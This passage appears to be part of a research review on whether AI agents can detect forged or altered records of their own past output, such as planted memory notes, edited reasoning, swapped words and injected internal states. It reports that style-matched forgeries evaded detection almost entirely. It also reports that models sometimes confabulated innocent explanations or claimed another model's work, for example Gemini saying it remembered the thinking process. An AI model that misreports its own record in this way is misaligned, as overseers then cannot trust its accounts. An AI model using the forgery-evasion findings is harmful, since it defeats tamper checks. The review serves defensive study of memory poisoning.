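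Inserting a complete earlier answer most closely resembles planting a note in an agent's memory. Opus detected 9% of these insertions when it had to answer immediately. Asking it to reason first, or explaining how prefilling works, raised its balanced accuracy to about 70%.

Detection in the Claude models depended heavily on style. When another model rephrased the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose nearly fivefold. In Wang and colleagues' standard set-up, the tested model wrote the inserted text itself on request, without examples. To match the model's own style more closely, they also tried giving it five of its own genuine answers to imitate. The table shows the effect on Opus 4.5.

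| Inserted text | Detected, standard version | Detected, written to imitate genuine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| A whole earlier answer | 9% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the insertions in its reasoning, but only 4% when the insertions imitated five examples of its writing. An intruder with access to the memory store would have far more than five examples to imitate. With some models, the intruder would not need to imitate the writing at all. DeepSeek V3 accepted practically all of the insertions as its own even when the researchers rewrote them in pirate dialect.

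In longer records of agents' work, the models also relied on other clues, some of them misleading. Wang and colleagues had six models complete coding tasks, simulated office tasks and ordinary chats, then asked each model which of the resulting transcripts were its own. Opus 4.5 did well on the coding work and was near chance on the chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded. In one case Gemini claimed a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." This bias toward claiming successful work would help an attacker who plants invented successes, as in MemoryGraft. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, said that most of its own successful coding work was not its own.

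### Noticing, saying so and resisting

A model notices a change to its record if the change affects its processing or its answer to a direct question. It can also mention the change without being asked, or resist it by declining to act on the altered text. The experiments show that any of these can happen without the others.

Wang and colleagues recorded whether the model flagged the insertion and whether it went back to its own preference. Opus 4.5 did only one of these in 32% to 40% of trials.

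| Inserted text | Flagged it but went along with it | Returned to its own view without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Start of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| A whole earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

Across all eight models, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Rephrasing the text in another model's style made the Claude models much more likely to flag it but had essentially no effect on resistance. Resistance depended instead on whether the text opposed the model's preference. The odds that a model would end up disagreeing with the text were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text opposed its preference than when the text supported it.

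The gap between resisting insertions and detecting them widened in a test with more serious questions, about ethics and whether the model would seek power. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of insertions in its reasoning, up from 49% for trivial questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting them fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected openly, it either criticised the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. After rejecting an absurd moral judgement that the researchers had written, it said that its first response "was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

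A model can reject planted text and still believe it wrote that text. Rejecting the text is enough if the only aim is to prevent a harmful action, but it doesn't alert anyone that an intruder has changed the records. It also works only when the model has a settled view that conflicts with the text. Opus prefers lo-fi music to pop and honesty to deception, but it has no such preference that would lead it to reject a changed account number.

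Models seldom mention tampering unless asked. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, some with one of the assistant's turns replaced. When asked to estimate the chance of tampering, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more likely to have been tampered with than an original one about 80% of the time, the best result of the 14. When asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. In one conversation, about a user's anger at a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced a reply with an unrelated passage about a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told only to continue, it carried on with the original subject and ignored the passage.

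An office could add a standing warning to the agent's instructions. In the preference tests, a warning raised Opus 4.5's detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45 points. But in the test with whole earlier answers, Opus abandoned its earlier answer in 12% of untouched conversations with the warning, up from 1% without it. An agent that dropped 12% of its genuine notes would cause considerable trouble in an accounts department.

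### A swapped word that no model reports

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models by changing their words as they wrote. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Each model answered 100 simple factual questions with each of 101 replacements, for a total of 10,100 trials. Nobody told the models about the replacements or asked whether anything was wrong.

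Cetoli measured the internal effect with surprisal, $s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token $x_t$ it then wrote. For all 19 models, the average surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap was higher than in an untouched answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means the model's next tokens were typically about 42% less probable than usual.

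Fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been swapped, and the rate was no higher than 1.3% for any model. Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and between 1% and 46% remarked that a word was out of place. Replies that commented on the odd word usually gave a false, innocent explanation, such as a typing error or a mistake in the user's question. In one, the model claimed to have inserted "scarf" itself because it "was trying to be playful."

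The size of the rise in surprisal didn't predict whether a model would comment. Surprisal rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on the odd word in 13% of replies. The rise in Qwen2.5-14B was only a third as large, but it remarked on the word in 46% of replies. The rise may not amount to noticing in any useful sense, since almost any text becomes harder to predict after a nonsense word. It would also be a poor way to detect tampering with Norwick's note, because one four-digit number is about as unpredictable as another.

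### Changes inside the model

Researchers can also alter a model's internal state without changing any text. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, did this to six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while they read a request for a haiku. A model asked for a haiku about a cellphone might then write one about a quark. When Ou asked the models to quote the request back, they gave the planted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models whose poems could be scored reliably, 99% of the answers were about the planted topic.

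Warnings seldom helped. Even when a warning named the real topic, only 3% of the poems were about that topic alone. The models often made up a story about the user instead of suspecting interference. In one model, 29% of the reasoning after a warning described the user as confused, mistaken or having changed their mind, and the rest asserted the planted topic. Self-checks didn't help either, as the same model never returned to the real topic in 24 attempts. The model was checking its belief against an internal state that Ou had already changed.

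This looks worse than the result of an earlier experiment in which a model sometimes noticed such interference. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted the internal pattern for a single idea, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it detected an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, noticed and named the idea about 20% of the time under the best settings. The paper's online version adds that the publicly released models never reported a planted thought in 100 trials where none had been planted.

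Lindsey counts a model's report about itself as introspection only if the report is accurate, it depends on the internal state it describes, and that dependence does not run through text the model has already written. A model that rereads an odd sentence and concludes that something is wrong would not qualify. Lindsey also requires the model to have an internal representation of its own state, but the experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

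Later work suggests that models have this ability, but that it is limited. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify it. They tended to guess common, concrete ideas. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. They attribute the ability largely to the later training that teaches a model to act as an assistant, because it was strongest when the model was in that role.

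Ou attributes the difference from Lindsey's results to what each experiment changed. Lindsey added a foreign idea, which the model could still compare with the rest of its input. Ou overwrote the model's representation of the request, which left the model nothing intact to compare it with. The two studies also used different models, and Ou notes that nobody has tried this on the most advanced ones.

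Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the problem of a false note. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the internal pattern for bread earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intended. The model's answer changed although the text was the same, so the model must have used its internal activity from before the word appeared.

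This doesn't help the agent with the identical notes, because without a researcher's interference, the model's internal activity depends only on the text it has read, so two identical transcripts produce the same state. The model can compare a word with what it was about to write, given everything that came before. To do this for the note of 10 March, it would need the whole session that led to the note. The memory store usually keeps only the note, and an intruder who can forge a note may be able to forge the session as well.

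### From an edited conversation to a stored note

In the tests by Napa, Wang, Cetoli and their colleagues, the model has to judge text that appears to be its own, as it would with a poisoned store. Most of these tests gave the model help that an agent wouldn't have on 24 March. The surrounding conversation was still there, and in the most successful tests somebody asked about tampering.

Some models are much worse at noticing a false record of their choice when their reasons for it are missing. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models choose the better of two answers and then calmly told each one that it had chosen the other. Nine almost always objected. But when the record of the first exchange contained only the choice, without the model's reasons, the share of false claims that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly easier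 to mislead, while six still caught nearly every false claim. Notes in a memory store usually record only the conclusion too. People without a record are also unreliable. Wu showed 50 volunteers the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked, and they missed 91% of the swaps.

Memory poisoning changes text that an agent reads, whereas Ou changed the model's internal state, which requires control of the computer running the model. When Ou put a similar false request into the prompt as ordinary text, the warning did correct it. An agent with a false note and a clear warning should therefore have a better chance of correcting the error than Ou's models did.

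Agents may also give too much weight to notes that appear to be their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that answer in the prompt. The tendency almost disappeared when the researchers told the model that a different model had given the answer. This may explain why FARMA labels its forgeries as the agent's work. It also suggests that a runtime could reduce the effect by presenting old notes as records of uncertain origin, though the experiment did not test stored notes.

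An agent's notes can mislead it even if nobody has tampered with them. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents wrote notes after harmless interactions, and every model later took more unsafe actions with its notes than without any memory. With notes, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from about 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 5% for Claude Fable 5, which is much newer than the Claude models in the tampering experiments.

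That range is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact detection rates. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and the open models that Napa, Cetoli and Ou tested were already smaller or less capable than the leading models at the time. Napa and colleagues expect the leading commercial models to do better, but the developers don't let outsiders edit those models' reasoning. Wang and colleagues' best detectors were among the newest models they tested, so current models may well catch more of the clumsy forgeries, though they still couldn't distinguish two identical notes.

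None of these experiments tests whether an agent can find forged records in a store it has built up over weeks. Karamchandani and colleagues measured whether agents act on forged logs, but not whether they recognise them as forged. Liu and colleagues used a model separate from the agent as an auditor and instructed it to remove manipulative, toxic or incoherent text, which doesn't describe a short note about a bank account. The clean-up requests in MemSecBench are closer to such a test, but they come from a user who already wants something removed.

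A direct test would replace some of an agent's notes with forgeries that match its style, and leave other agents' notes untouched to measure false alarms. It would record separately whether the agent identifies the forgeries when asked, whether it mentions them during ordinary work, and whether it acts on them. It should also include false notes that the agent wrote itself after reading a fraudulent email, because an agent could correctly recognise those as its own work and still pay the wrong account.
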